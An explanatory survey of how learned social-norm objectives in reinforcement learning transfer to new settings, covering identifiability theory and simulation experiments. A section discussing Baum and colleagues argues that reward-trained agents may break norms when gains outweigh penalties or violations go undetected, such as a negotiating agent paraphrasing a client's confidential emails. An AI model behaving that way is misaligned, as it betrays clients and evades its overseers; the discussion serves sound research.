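# Generalization of learned norm objectives beyond their training environments

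## What a learned norm objective is and what it means for it to transfer

A learned norm objective is a function that scores how well an agent's conduct fits a social norm. A learning algorithm fits the function to evidence of how people behave or what they approve of. Engineers then train a software agent or robot on two scores, one for completing its task and one for behaving acceptably while doing so. The evidence behind the norm score always comes from particular people doing particular things in a particular place. The objective transfers if it still ranks conduct correctly in a setting that supplied none of that evidence.

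A norm here means a community's standard for what conduct is permitted, usually backed by disapproval or a penalty for those who break it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a community permits from what is physically possible. An agent can always carry out a forbidden action, and the sanction comes afterwards. The paper's example is a new member of staff on the first day at a care home, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. No written rules cover these norms. Some may be arbitrary, so the newcomer cannot work them out from the demands of the job.

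### The task reward and the norm reward

Most of the research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in a state, which might include where it stands, who else is in the room, and what it is carrying. It takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time. The dynamics of an environment are the rules that determine how actions change the state.

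Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, illustrate the two kinds of reward with a robot in a post office. Its task reward rises with every form it stamps. Customers who need help do not enter into that number, so an agent trained on it alone has no reason to help them. A norm reward supplies one. The simplest way to use both is to add them:

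R(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + λ · R_norm(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up for a given improvement in conduct. The norm has no effect when λ is zero, and when λ is very large the agent may behave impeccably but stamp nothing. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the norm term is a penalty of λ each time the agent draws a sanction.

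In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a six-by-six grid, where it earned a task reward of 0.1 for every time step it spent at a fire extinguisher in a burning room. Six lost people were also on the grid, but saving them earned no task reward. The researchers learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by an artificial agent that saved as many people as it could. To weight the two rewards, they showed pairs of runs to a simulated expert, which preferred the run that saved more people. After about 10 such comparisons, the trained agent consistently saved everyone, giving up some time at the extinguisher to do so.

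The weight λ is hard to set in practice. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that the two rewards may have different scales, and that a badly tuned sum can produce a policy that neither follows the norm nor finishes the task. The weight also complicates transfer, because the norm reward can transfer while the balance set by λ does not. For example, if a violation subtracts 5 points and the shortcut it opens up adds 3, the agent complies. If the same shortcut adds 8 points in another building, the agent breaks the norm there, even though the norm reward classifies the act exactly as before.

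It is fairly clear that the extra term can change behaviour. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compared two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One learned from the task reward alone. The other was also rewarded for making outcomes predictable, aligning its values with the other party's and taking account of who had the advantage. Only the agent with the added terms performed as well as language-model agents that reasoned from the same principles. However, the researchers chose those terms themselves, so the comparison tests the combined objective but doesn't show how well an algorithm could have learned the terms from people.

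There are two common alternatives to a weighted sum. With a constraint, as Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) define it in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agent maximizes its task reward while keeping the expected cost of its violations within a fixed limit, which may be zero. Policy shaping leaves the reward unchanged and alters the choice of action directly. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) blend the action probabilities of an agent trained only on its task with those from a model of ethical conduct. Both methods depend on a learned model of the norm, so the question of transfer is much the same.

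### Where the norm model comes from

One source is demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by someone assumed to behave properly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from them the reward that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of cars merging onto a crowded freeway, where recorded trajectories contain information about how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. Demonstrations are informative about norms when the demonstrator passes up task reward. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a lion sitting on the shorter of two bridges. The expert takes the longer one, and a learner that has the task reward can infer that the short bridge is off limits without ever having seen the lion. Because the learner has the prohibition without the reason for it, it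 can't tell that the prohibition may no longer apply if the lion moves.

A norm objective can also be learned from labels. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to predict annotators' labels in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games whose available actions are labeled for deception, stealing, killing and other wrongs. Norms can also be learned from sanctions. In NormGym, a red cross appears for one time step on any agent that breaks the local norm, and everyone present can see it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) is an earlier example of learning from sanctions.

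The remaining source is broad text, which yields a norm prior, a model of acceptable conduct that exists before the agent starts its task. The classifier that Al Nahian and colleagues used was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) used a language model trained on scenarios of everyday morality, and lowered the value of any action whose immorality score passed a threshold. With text, nobody has to demonstrate good behaviour in the agent's own task, but every use of the model requires transfer, for example from the comic strip to the dilemmas of a post office clerk.

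### Four ways in which the setting can change

Machine-learning researchers call a difference between training situations and later ones a distribution shift. The term covers several kinds of difference. Suppose a care robot has learned, in one common room, not to pass between the residents and the television.

The mildest change is a new state in the same environment. Tonight a resident has wheeled her chair right up to the screen, which the robot has never seen before, but the room and the rule are the same. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that "generalisation" historically meant handling this kind of change in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues test for it by keeping the floor plan and sampling new starting positions and goals for everyone in it.

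The layout or the dynamics may also change. The robot may move upstairs, where the television stands beside the door, or someone may wax the floor, so that the robot takes longer to stop. A movement that was harmless before may now carry the robot across the residents' view. Researchers have tested changes in dynamics less often than changes in state. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states and 19 varied the dynamics, but only one varied the dynamics alone.

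The robot may also get a new task, such as collecting cups instead of delivering medicine. This changes the task reward but not the norm. The new task can still take the robot to places the old one never did, such as the low table in front of the screen, and evidence gathered while it delivered medicine may have little bearing on that spot.

Finally, the robot may enter a new community, or the same one on a different occasion. In another care home, the residents chat through every programme and nobody minds who walks past. In the old common room, on the afternoon of a memorial service, even a quiet trip for cups may be out of place. Unlike the other changes, this one alters which behaviour is correct. A norm reward that reproduces the first home's standard perfectly is wrong in the second, and more data from the first home will not help, because norms depend on place, role and occasion.

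Moving to a new environment tends to change several things at once. A driver who goes abroad meets unfamiliar streets, weather and customs together. If an experiment changes everything at once, researchers can tell that a norm objective failed, but not why.

### When the reward is right and the policy fails

"It transferred" can refer to the reward or to the policy, and one can transfer without the other. The clearest demonstration involves walking rather than norms. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. They also copied the behaviour directly with a separate imitation method. Then they shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs.

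The copied policy was close to the best possible on the intact body, but in the new body it could not move forward and scored −58.8. A fresh policy trained on the inferred reward turned the body to face its direction of travel, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward, which the researchers had hidden from the learning algorithm, gave 315.5. The inferred reward was therefore still good enough to train a policy for the new body, although the result fell well short of what the true reward could achieve.

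The same thing can happen with a norm. The care robot's policy may amount to "go left round the sofa". Upstairs there is no sofa on that side, so going left takes the robot through the residents' view. If its norm reward gives a low score to blocking the view, the reward is still correct upstairs, and retraining on it will produce a new route. If the reward only favoured going left, retraining will make the robot's behaviour worse. Fu and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze whose walls they moved between training and test. Learned rewards that could depend on the agent's actions as well as its location still encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. Those rewards had fitted the demonstrations in the original maze well enough, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

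Still, researchers have long expected rewards to transfer better than policies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi's survey gives the reasoning. A policy is worked out for one environment, and even a small change, such as in how noisy the agent's movements are, can make it unusable and is not straightforward to correct for. The reward is unaffected by such a change. If the new environment contains new states, the reward probably only needs to be extended to them, whereas the policy might have to be discarded.

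The same expectation appears in recent work. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers who demonstrate driving on a closed test track for a car that must later handle city streets. The car should optimize the recovered reward under city conditions rather than imitate the test-track driving. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that a reward can transfer "in principle".

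The caution seems right, and norms call for more of it than ordinary tasks do. The argument depends on the assumptions that the learner recovered the demonstrator's actual reward and that the same reward is correct in the new environment. The second assumption is trivial for running forwards, but it fails for a norm whenever the community changes. Extending a reward to new states is also difficult. Arora and Doshi list it among the main challenges of the field, because demonstrations often cover only a fraction of the states an agent could reach.

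### Three tests

The easiest test is to run the old policy unchanged in the new setting. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot policy transfer because the agent gets no further training there. The usual measure is the gap between the policy's average reward in training settings and in test settings. A small gap can mislead, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both. A robot may also commit no violations only because breaking the norm would not have helped it reach its goal in the new setting. Li and colleagues guard against this by building every test episode so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm, and they count an episode as a success only if the agent completes its task with no violation. A failure on this test could still mean either that the norm model was wrong or that only the policy was out of date.

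Retraining separates those possibilities. The experimenter places a new agent in the changed environment, trains it on the learned reward, and then scores the resulting behaviour by the true reward. Villin and colleagues define the loss for a learned reward r under dynamics P roughly as follows:

loss(r, P) = V(best policy for the true reward) − V(best policy for r)

V is the value a policy achieves under P, measured by the true reward, so a loss of zero means that training on r did no harm. This loss is a better measure than a numerical comparison of the two reward functions. As Arora and Doshi explain, rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour if they differ in a few states. Retraining is also the harshest of the tests, because the new agent searches for whatever earns a high learned reward, including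 behaviour that earns it by mistake. Measuring the loss requires the true reward, which is available in a simulation, where the experimenter wrote it, but not in a real care home.

Where no true reward exists, researchers compare the norm model's judgements with people's. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on one set of games and checked them against human labels in games the classifiers had not seen, where their average accuracy was 88.8 per cent. Al Nahian and colleagues report that the comic-strip classifier reached up to 90 per cent on the strip, and 83 and 85 per cent on two other collections of text with no further training. This kind of test can cover situations that no simulator does, and it is the only one of the three that directly uses the judgements of people who live in a new community.

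But no agent acts in this test. The accuracy is an average over situations the testers selected, whereas an agent in training selects its own and will be drawn to any action that earns high reward and that the model wrongly approves. A model that is right 90% of the time may therefore guide an agent well or badly, depending on which cases it gets wrong. The choice of labels also matters. Mujtaba and colleagues dropped the training examples on which their annotators disagreed, so their classifiers learned from the clearer cases.

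## Theory: what demonstrations can and cannot determine about a norm

Suppose a clinic wants a robot to carry samples between two doors the way a considerate person would. The direct route takes 4 steps and runs through a waiting area. The human demonstrator walks around the waiting area, which takes 7 steps. If each step adds one point, crossing the waiting area adds a penalty of p, and lower scores are better, the direct route scores 4 + p and the detour scores 7. The detour is better only if p is greater than 3, and that is all the demonstration shows. A penalty of 3.1 would explain the detour, and so would 5, 500 or an absolute ban. More demonstrations of the same detour would not narrow the range.

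A learning algorithm has to choose a specific penalty, and 5 is a reasonable choice. The robot then moves to a building where the direct route still takes 4 steps but the detour takes 15. Crossing saves 11 steps and incurs a penalty of 5, so an agent that maximizes the learned reward walks through the waiting area. Whether this is right depends on whether the community tolerates crossing when the alternative is long or never tolerates it, and the demonstrations fit both possibilities equally well.

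The problem gets worse when two features of a place always occur together. Suppose the waiting area has a blue floor and always has patients in it. The learner can assign one penalty to blue floors and another to walking among patients, and the demonstrations show only that the two penalties add up to more than 3. Each row below splits a total penalty of 5 differently between the two features. The entries give the agent's behaviour when a shortcut would save it 3 steps.

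| Penalty for blue floor | Penalty for patients | Blue floor with patients | Empty blue floor | Grey floor with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | goes round | goes round | walks through |
| 0 | 5 | goes round | walks through | goes round |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | goes round | walks through | walks through |

Only the sum of the penalties affects the choice in this waiting area, so more demonstrations there cannot distinguish the rows. But if the demonstrator crosses an empty blue floor somewhere else to save 3 steps, the penalty for blue must be below 3, which rules out the first row. Trained agents make this kind of mistake in experiments with misleading cues.

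### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

In the clinic, the learner has seen too few situations. Another ambiguity remains even if it knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every state. Fu and colleagues trace it to a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Take any reward r and change it as follows:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent gains reward for entering a state with a high Φ and loses about the same amount on leaving it. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The ranking of policies is therefore the same under the new reward as under the old one. Researchers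 call this potential-based shaping.

The cancellation can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose Φ is 10 in the corridor that leads round the waiting area and zero everywhere else, and ignore discounting. A learner that attaches rewards to actions may then add 10 points for "turn left at the door", because left leads into the corridor, and subtract 10 for the step that leaves the corridor. In the clinic, these changes cancel. In a new building where left leads straight into the waiting area, the robot gains the 10 points but never takes the step that would remove them, so the penalty of 5 no longer deters it.

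Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom a complete record of behaviour leaves. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free. In a small building with 100 positions and 4 possible moves, perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy supplies 300 of the 400 numbers needed. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of the free numbers v(s), exactly one reward fits:

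r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, E stands for the average over possible next states, and v(s) is the value of being in state s, counting everything that follows. Behaviour reveals how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of the attraction is immediate and how much lies in what comes next. Someone who avoids a corridor may think it wrong to walk there, or may think it leads somewhere one shouldn't go.

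Most of these theorems assume that the demonstrator is entropy-regularized, which means that worse actions become exponentially rarer but never disappear. The remaining symbol, the temperature τ, sets how random the choices are. If the demonstrator in the clinic chooses only between the two routes, and τ is one point, the ratio of crossings to detours is e^(3 − p). A penalty of 5 would produce a crossing on about 12% of trips, so an observer could estimate the penalty by counting crossings. A penalty of 20 would produce about one crossing in 24 million trips.

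Norm data fit this assumption badly. When people keep a norm strictly, there are no lapses to count, and the formula has no finite value for an action with probability zero. When people do lapse, the cause may be distraction or ignorance of the norm rather than a close calculation about steps. But the theory is of little use without the assumption because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour.

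### When a recovered reward carries over

Restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, then a learned reward that explains the demonstrator's policy equals the true one up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the learned reward transfers to any dynamics. The restriction rules out shaping because the term γΦ(s′) depends on the state an action leads to, and a reward that ignores actions can include such a term only if Φ is the same for every state the agent could reach next.

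The theorem also requires the dynamics to connect all the states through chains of links, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. For example, the theorem does not apply to a chess piece that must move one square up, down, left or right on every turn. Each move takes the piece to a square of the opposite color, so no black square is linked to a white one. If the piece may also stay where it is, the theorem applies.

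Fu and colleagues tested the idea in random environments with 16 states. The state-only reward matched the true one and produced optimal behaviour after they changed the dynamics. A reward that could also depend on actions produced behaviour only slightly better than random.

Some norms satisfy the restriction, such as "Keep out of the waiting area", which concerns where the robot is. Many others concern what someone does, or how they came to be where they are. A resident at the front of the queue for snacks may have waited or pushed in, and a state that records only positions cannot distinguish the two. An engineer can add the history to the state, but has to know beforehand which parts matter.

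For norms about actions, a second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators who share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics determine it up to a constant. Two different discount factors can have the same effect. Each environment leaves n numbers free, but one reward has to fit both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a researcher can check:

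rank [ I − γ₁T₁ | I − γ₂T₂ ] = 2n − 1

T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments, stacked for all the actions, and I is the identity matrix, stacked in the same way. There are 2n unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. A rank of 2n − 1 leaves only the constant undetermined. The condition may be easy to meet when the dynamics have no special structure. In environments with 18 states and random dynamics, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 for all 100 random seeds.

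Norm data don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. The theorem assumes that both demonstrators have the same reward, which is false if they come from care homes with different customs. It also assumes that the environments have the same states and actions and differ only in how actions change the state. The closest match is probably a single community that often rearranges its furniture. Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner knows the policy in every state, including what the demonstrator would do on an empty blue floor, and this information is missing in the clinic.

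Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to identify if the learner considers only weighted sums of a few chosen features. This result requires the features to be linearly independent. In the clinic, "blue floor" and "patients" are not, because each is present exactly when the other is.

They also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Their examples of such variables include the weather and the stock market. Much of the context that matters to a norm is similar, such as the hour or whether today is a holiday. Still, the result is less damaging for norms than it sounds. One thing that remains undetermined is a bonus that depends only on such a variable. For example, the learned reward might include 50 points for every hour of a memorial service. That bonus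 does no harm while the robot can't influence the service, but it could do a great deal of harm if a later task lets the robot extend or cancel one.

A reward can therefore transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from demonstrators in two environments transfers to a third exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around and the agent cannot affect the wind. Demonstrations from four environments with different winds were not enough to identify the reward, but any reward that fitted all four led to optimal behaviour under other wind distributions.

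### Limited data

These results assume perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. Real learners have a finite number of demonstrations, so they can only find a reward under which the demonstrators look nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be a complete reversal of the true one.

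Their counterexample has two states, and the demonstrator earns a point only for being in the second. In one environment, actions have no effect on where the demonstrator goes next. In the other, one action in one state has a small effect. Because actions matter so little, almost any behaviour is nearly optimal. The opposite of the true reward therefore explains the behaviour of both demonstrators almost perfectly, even though the pair of environments passes the rank test. An agent trained on the reversed reward performs badly once it enters an environment where it has control. Learning a norm from people whom a crowd carries along poses a similar problem, because where they end up is weak evidence of where they wanted to be.

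Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle θ that measures how different the two environments are. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / [ c · sin²(θ/2) ]

where the constant c depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. They confirmed the pattern on a windy grid, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The learned reward transferred better when the winds were stronger and so made the environments more different. They used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator, which is far more than anyone is likely to collect of people walking round a waiting area.

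The constant in the bound on ε can also be large. With the usual form of entropy regularization, it contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward. If R equals τ and γ is 0.9, this factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case, so actual losses may be much smaller. But the factor grows as τ shrinks, that is, as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, so the guarantees are weakest where people observe a norm most reliably.

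The result for small changes is more encouraging. A reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers, with limited error, to environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original. The learned reward is therefore more reliable for a robot that moves to a nearly identical ward than for one that moves to a different kind of building.

Two papers from 2026 take different approaches to the remaining ambiguity. Hao and colleagues resolve it by convention, specifying the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy. For instance, they might assume that standing still is always worth zero. The reward is then unique, but only because of this assumption, since the data alone don't determine it. For a norm the assumption can be false, as it would be for a robot standing still in front of the television. Hao and colleagues then show that estimating the reward and the new policy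 together reduces the damage from errors in the demonstrations, and support this with tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their guarantee for this joint method also requires demonstrations that cover the states the agent will visit in the new environment.

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator next. It picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that the loss in an environment P is at most of the order of

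C/N + b(P)

where N is the number of demonstrations, C is a constant, and b(P) reflects how far good behaviour in P depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. In the clinic, the split between blue floor and patients belongs to b(P).

In sets of 100 small mazes, a version of their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all the reachable squares were worth the same. The same version also did best in environments the learner had never seen. After 100 demonstrations across a varied set of ten environments, its worst loss in 1,000 new ones was 0.13, compared with 0.20 for a learner that took the environments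 in turn and 0.24 for one that stayed in a single environment.

The guarantees cover only small environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Still, the method suggests that a sensible way to collect norm data is to look for situations that distinguish between the remaining explanations. A demonstration with an empty blue floor would be more informative than another thousand detours. Some situations are harder to arrange than others, though. A researcher can move the chairs in a common room, but can hardly stage a memorial service to learn what people permit there.

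### Penalties and prohibitions

So far this section has treated the norm as a penalty, but the demonstrator may instead have been following a rule. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study demonstrators who act under a constraint, which limits the expected amount of violation. Under mild conditions, such a demonstrator behaves exactly like one who faces no limit but incurs a penalty of the right size. A learner might therefore ignore the limit and learn only the penalty.

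But the penalty needed depends on the environment. In the clinic, any penalty above 3 keeps the agent out of the waiting area, whereas the building with the 15-step detour requires a penalty above 11. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics and new limits only if the learner has recovered the demonstrator's true reward up to a constant. A reward that includes the penalty for one building does not meet this condition, so it has no such guarantee.

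In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) turn a similar observation into a general argument about training AI agents. They claim that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. Reward-based training makes a policy more likely the more reward it earns, so it can penalize a violation but cannot remove that type of action from the options the agent weighs. An agent that holds the norm in this way will break it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Training also penalizes only the violations that somebody or something detects, so the penalty the agent learns is fitted to those cases.

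Their example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must keep its client's messages confidential. The norm forbids disclosure in any form, whether the agent forwards a message, quotes it or paraphrases it. Under the norm, the prospect of closing the deal is also no reason to disclose. The norm isn't absolute, since the agent might rightly forward a message that reveals a threat to someone's safety, but another norm would justify that, not the value of the deal. By contrast, a valuable enough deal outweighs a penalty for disclosure, and if training penalized only forwarding and quoting, a paraphrase may incur a smaller penalty or none.

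A higher penalty can work as a ban in a closed environment with known limits. If an agent can never save more than 100 steps by crossing, a penalty of 101 is enough. But the engineer has to choose that number, because the demonstrations showed only that the penalty exceeds 3, and it fails in a building where crossing saves 200 steps. Very large penalties also distort behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% risk of brushing past the waiting area lowers the expected score by 10 points, so the agent will walk up to 10 extra steps to avoid a risk that most people would ignore.

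Baum and colleagues allow an exception for strict priority. If the agent compares options first by how well they respect the norm, and considers the task only to break ties, then no amount of task reward can outweigh a violation. They add that such an ordering fixes the same priority in every context, and that practical methods enforce it only within a tolerance. In the clinic, a robot with this ordering would take a detour of 10,000 steps to avoid a single crossing, even when carrying urgent medicine, unless the norm objective also accounted for the urgency. The ordering also does nothing to prevent violations that the norm objective does not register.

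Constraints are a harder case for the argument than Baum and colleagues suggest. They cite a method that trains language models under an explicit limit on harmfulness, and they note that it enforces the limit through a penalty that it adjusts until the limit holds on average. This is accurate and matches the equivalence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved. But if engineers retrain the robot in the second building under the same constraint, training will raise the penalty from 5 to above 11, so the constraint transfers even though the original penalty does not. The argument therefore applies fully to a fixed penalty and to a policy that nobody retrains, but less well to an agent that keeps training under the constraint.

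A reward also does not fully determine the policy that training produces, just as behaviour in the clinic example did not determine the reward. Suppose the penalty for crossing was 5, and crossing never saved more than 3 steps in training. A policy of never crossing and a policy of crossing only to save more than 5 steps would behave identically in training and earn the same rewards, so training could produce either. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a network, and say that their claim concerns what training encodes and selects for. Their conclusion about behaviour also depends on the premise that the agent weighs gains against penalties. That premise is safest for agents that plan with the learned reward or retrain on it in each new setting, and less certain for an agent that follows a habit acquired in training.

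They also allow an exception for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce demonstrations, or learns from documents that explain the norms and sometimes the reasons for them. This training sets no penalty for violations, so their claim about penalties does not apply. The exception is a large one for norms learned from demonstrations, because the same recordings of people walking round a waiting area can train a policy by direct imitation or yield a penalty through inverse reinforcement learning. Only in the second case can a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for breaking the norm. The imitating policy is still prone to fail when the layout changes, as copied policies usually are.

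The premise that training penalizes only registered violations is hard to dispute, but which violations go unregistered depends on the source of the norm. If the agent learns from sanctions, a violation goes unpenalized when no bystander sees it. A learned norm objective can score every step in a simulator, but it misses violations that it does not recognize, such as walking among patients on a grey floor when it has learned to penalize this only on blue floors. Baum and colleagues grant that a trained policy may disfavor, to some degree, violations that training never penalized. How strongly it does so depends on how the learning algorithm generalizes, which their premises do not specify.

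## Simulation experiments that reuse a learned norm in new tasks and layouts

The theorems mostly concern small environments and learners that know the demonstrator's policy exactly. Several research groups have tested transfer in simulation, using neural networks and between a handful and a few hundred demonstrations. Typically, they give a simulated demonstrator a rule and have a learner infer it from demonstrations in one setting. They then train a new agent under the inferred rule in another setting. Because the researchers wrote the original rule, they can count every time the new agent breaks it.

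Most of these rules forbid entering a region or tilting an object too far. They are not social norms in the full sense, because nobody disapproves when the agent breaks them. The learner still faces a similar problem, since it has to work out what the demonstrator was avoiding.

### New bodies

Anwar and colleagues inferred a constraint from one simulated robot and transferred it to two others. The original robot was a four-legged ant that earned reward for getting far from its starting area. Walking backwards is easier for the ant than walking forwards, so the researchers banned every position with x below −3. They then applied the inferred constraint to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple "point" robot with a different task, which earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. That circular path runs through the banned region.

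They compared their method with two simpler ones. One was a classifier trained to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from that of an agent unaware of the ban. The other adapted a standard imitation method, and it did as well as theirs in the original task. In the new task, only agents trained under the constraint from their method performed at expert level. Agents trained with the other two methods committed no violations, but they earned less than an agent that ignored the ban, even though each of that agent's runs ended at its first violation. The constraints from those two methods had evidently forbidden far too much. Good performance in the original task and an absence of violations in the new one were therefore not enough to show that a constraint had transferred.

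The ant's state consists of 113 numbers, most of which describe its body and mean nothing for a robot without legs. To transfer the constraint to the point robot, Anwar and colleagues therefore retrained it using only the ant's x and y coordinates, which both robots have.

A constraint on position can also depend on the demonstrator's body in a less obvious way, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025). A careful driver in a forest avoids hitting trees and also avoids every position and heading from which a collision is inevitable. Safe demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so the learner cannot distinguish a tree from the zone in front of it. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealized learner forbids the whole zone, whose size depends on the car's steering and brakes as well as on the tree.

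One experiment used two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle. One car had about twice as much control over its speed and turning as the other. The learner trained on demonstrations from roughly 200 pairs of start and goal positions for each car. The constraint it learned from the more agile car resembled the obstacle itself, while the constraint from the less agile car covered a larger area.

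Qadri and colleagues derived the consequences for transfer mathematically and did not train agents to test them. A constraint learned from a fully agile car suits a clumsier one, which can add whatever safety margin it needs, but a constraint learned from a clumsy car makes an agile one too cautious. Moving a constraint from a moderately agile car to a clumsy one also causes excess caution, because the clumsy car adds its own margin to the one already in the constraint. Similarly, a care home worker with a heavy trolley might keep far from residents because the trolley is slow to stop, and a robot that learns from this worker could mistake the extra distance for the norm.

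Experiments on learned constraints commonly use agile systems, for which the states that inevitably lead to failure are nearly the same as the obstacle itself, so transfer may look easier than it is. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several bodies and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, but they have not tested this. Villin and colleagues' method relies on similar variety to learn rewards.

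### New objects, new layouts and rules about order

A learned norm can also include parts of the task it was learned from. For example, a care robot that watched people deliver medicine might learn staying near the medicine cupboard as a norm. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to prevent this by learning the task and the constraint together. Their algorithm infers one reward for the demonstrator's whole behaviour, attributes as much of it as possible to the task, and treats the remainder as the constraint.

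In Jang and colleagues' main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a target without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Their algorithm learned a constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. They then trained agents under that constraint and tested them in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object. Half of the environments had random start and goal positions. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs. With the two objects absent from the demonstrations, it beat the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. The success rates of Anwar and colleagues' method and two others fell drastically when the object changed.

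Another test suggests why. In 100 simple reaching environments, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each learned constraint correlated with the true task reward. The correlation was close to zero for their own method but high for the others, so those constraints still contained parts of the old task. Their method also had the lowest violation rates when a robot had to follow new walls at a fixed distance or wipe new surfaces with enough force. On a real robot arm, the method learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar, and the arm then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts.

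The separation works partly because the researchers specified what could count as the task. For the tray, they allowed the task reward to depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so the constraint had to account for the object's tilt. It is less obvious what to specify for a care worker, whose job may include being considerate.

All the constraints so far apply to one moment at a time, but many norms depend on what happened before, such as waiting until the light turns green. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". Its algorithm searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that agents trained without it tend to break. It then trains an agent under the formula, adds that agent's behaviour to the examples the next formula should rule out, and repeats.

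One of their rules required an agent to always avoid red regions, and to avoid blue regions until it had reached a green one. The algorithm learned from 20 demonstrations. The test workspaces were 1.5 times as large, and their regions differed in number, size and placement. In another task, a gripper had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting the peg. The holes tilted by at most 10 degrees in training, and by 45 or 90 degrees in either direction in the tests.

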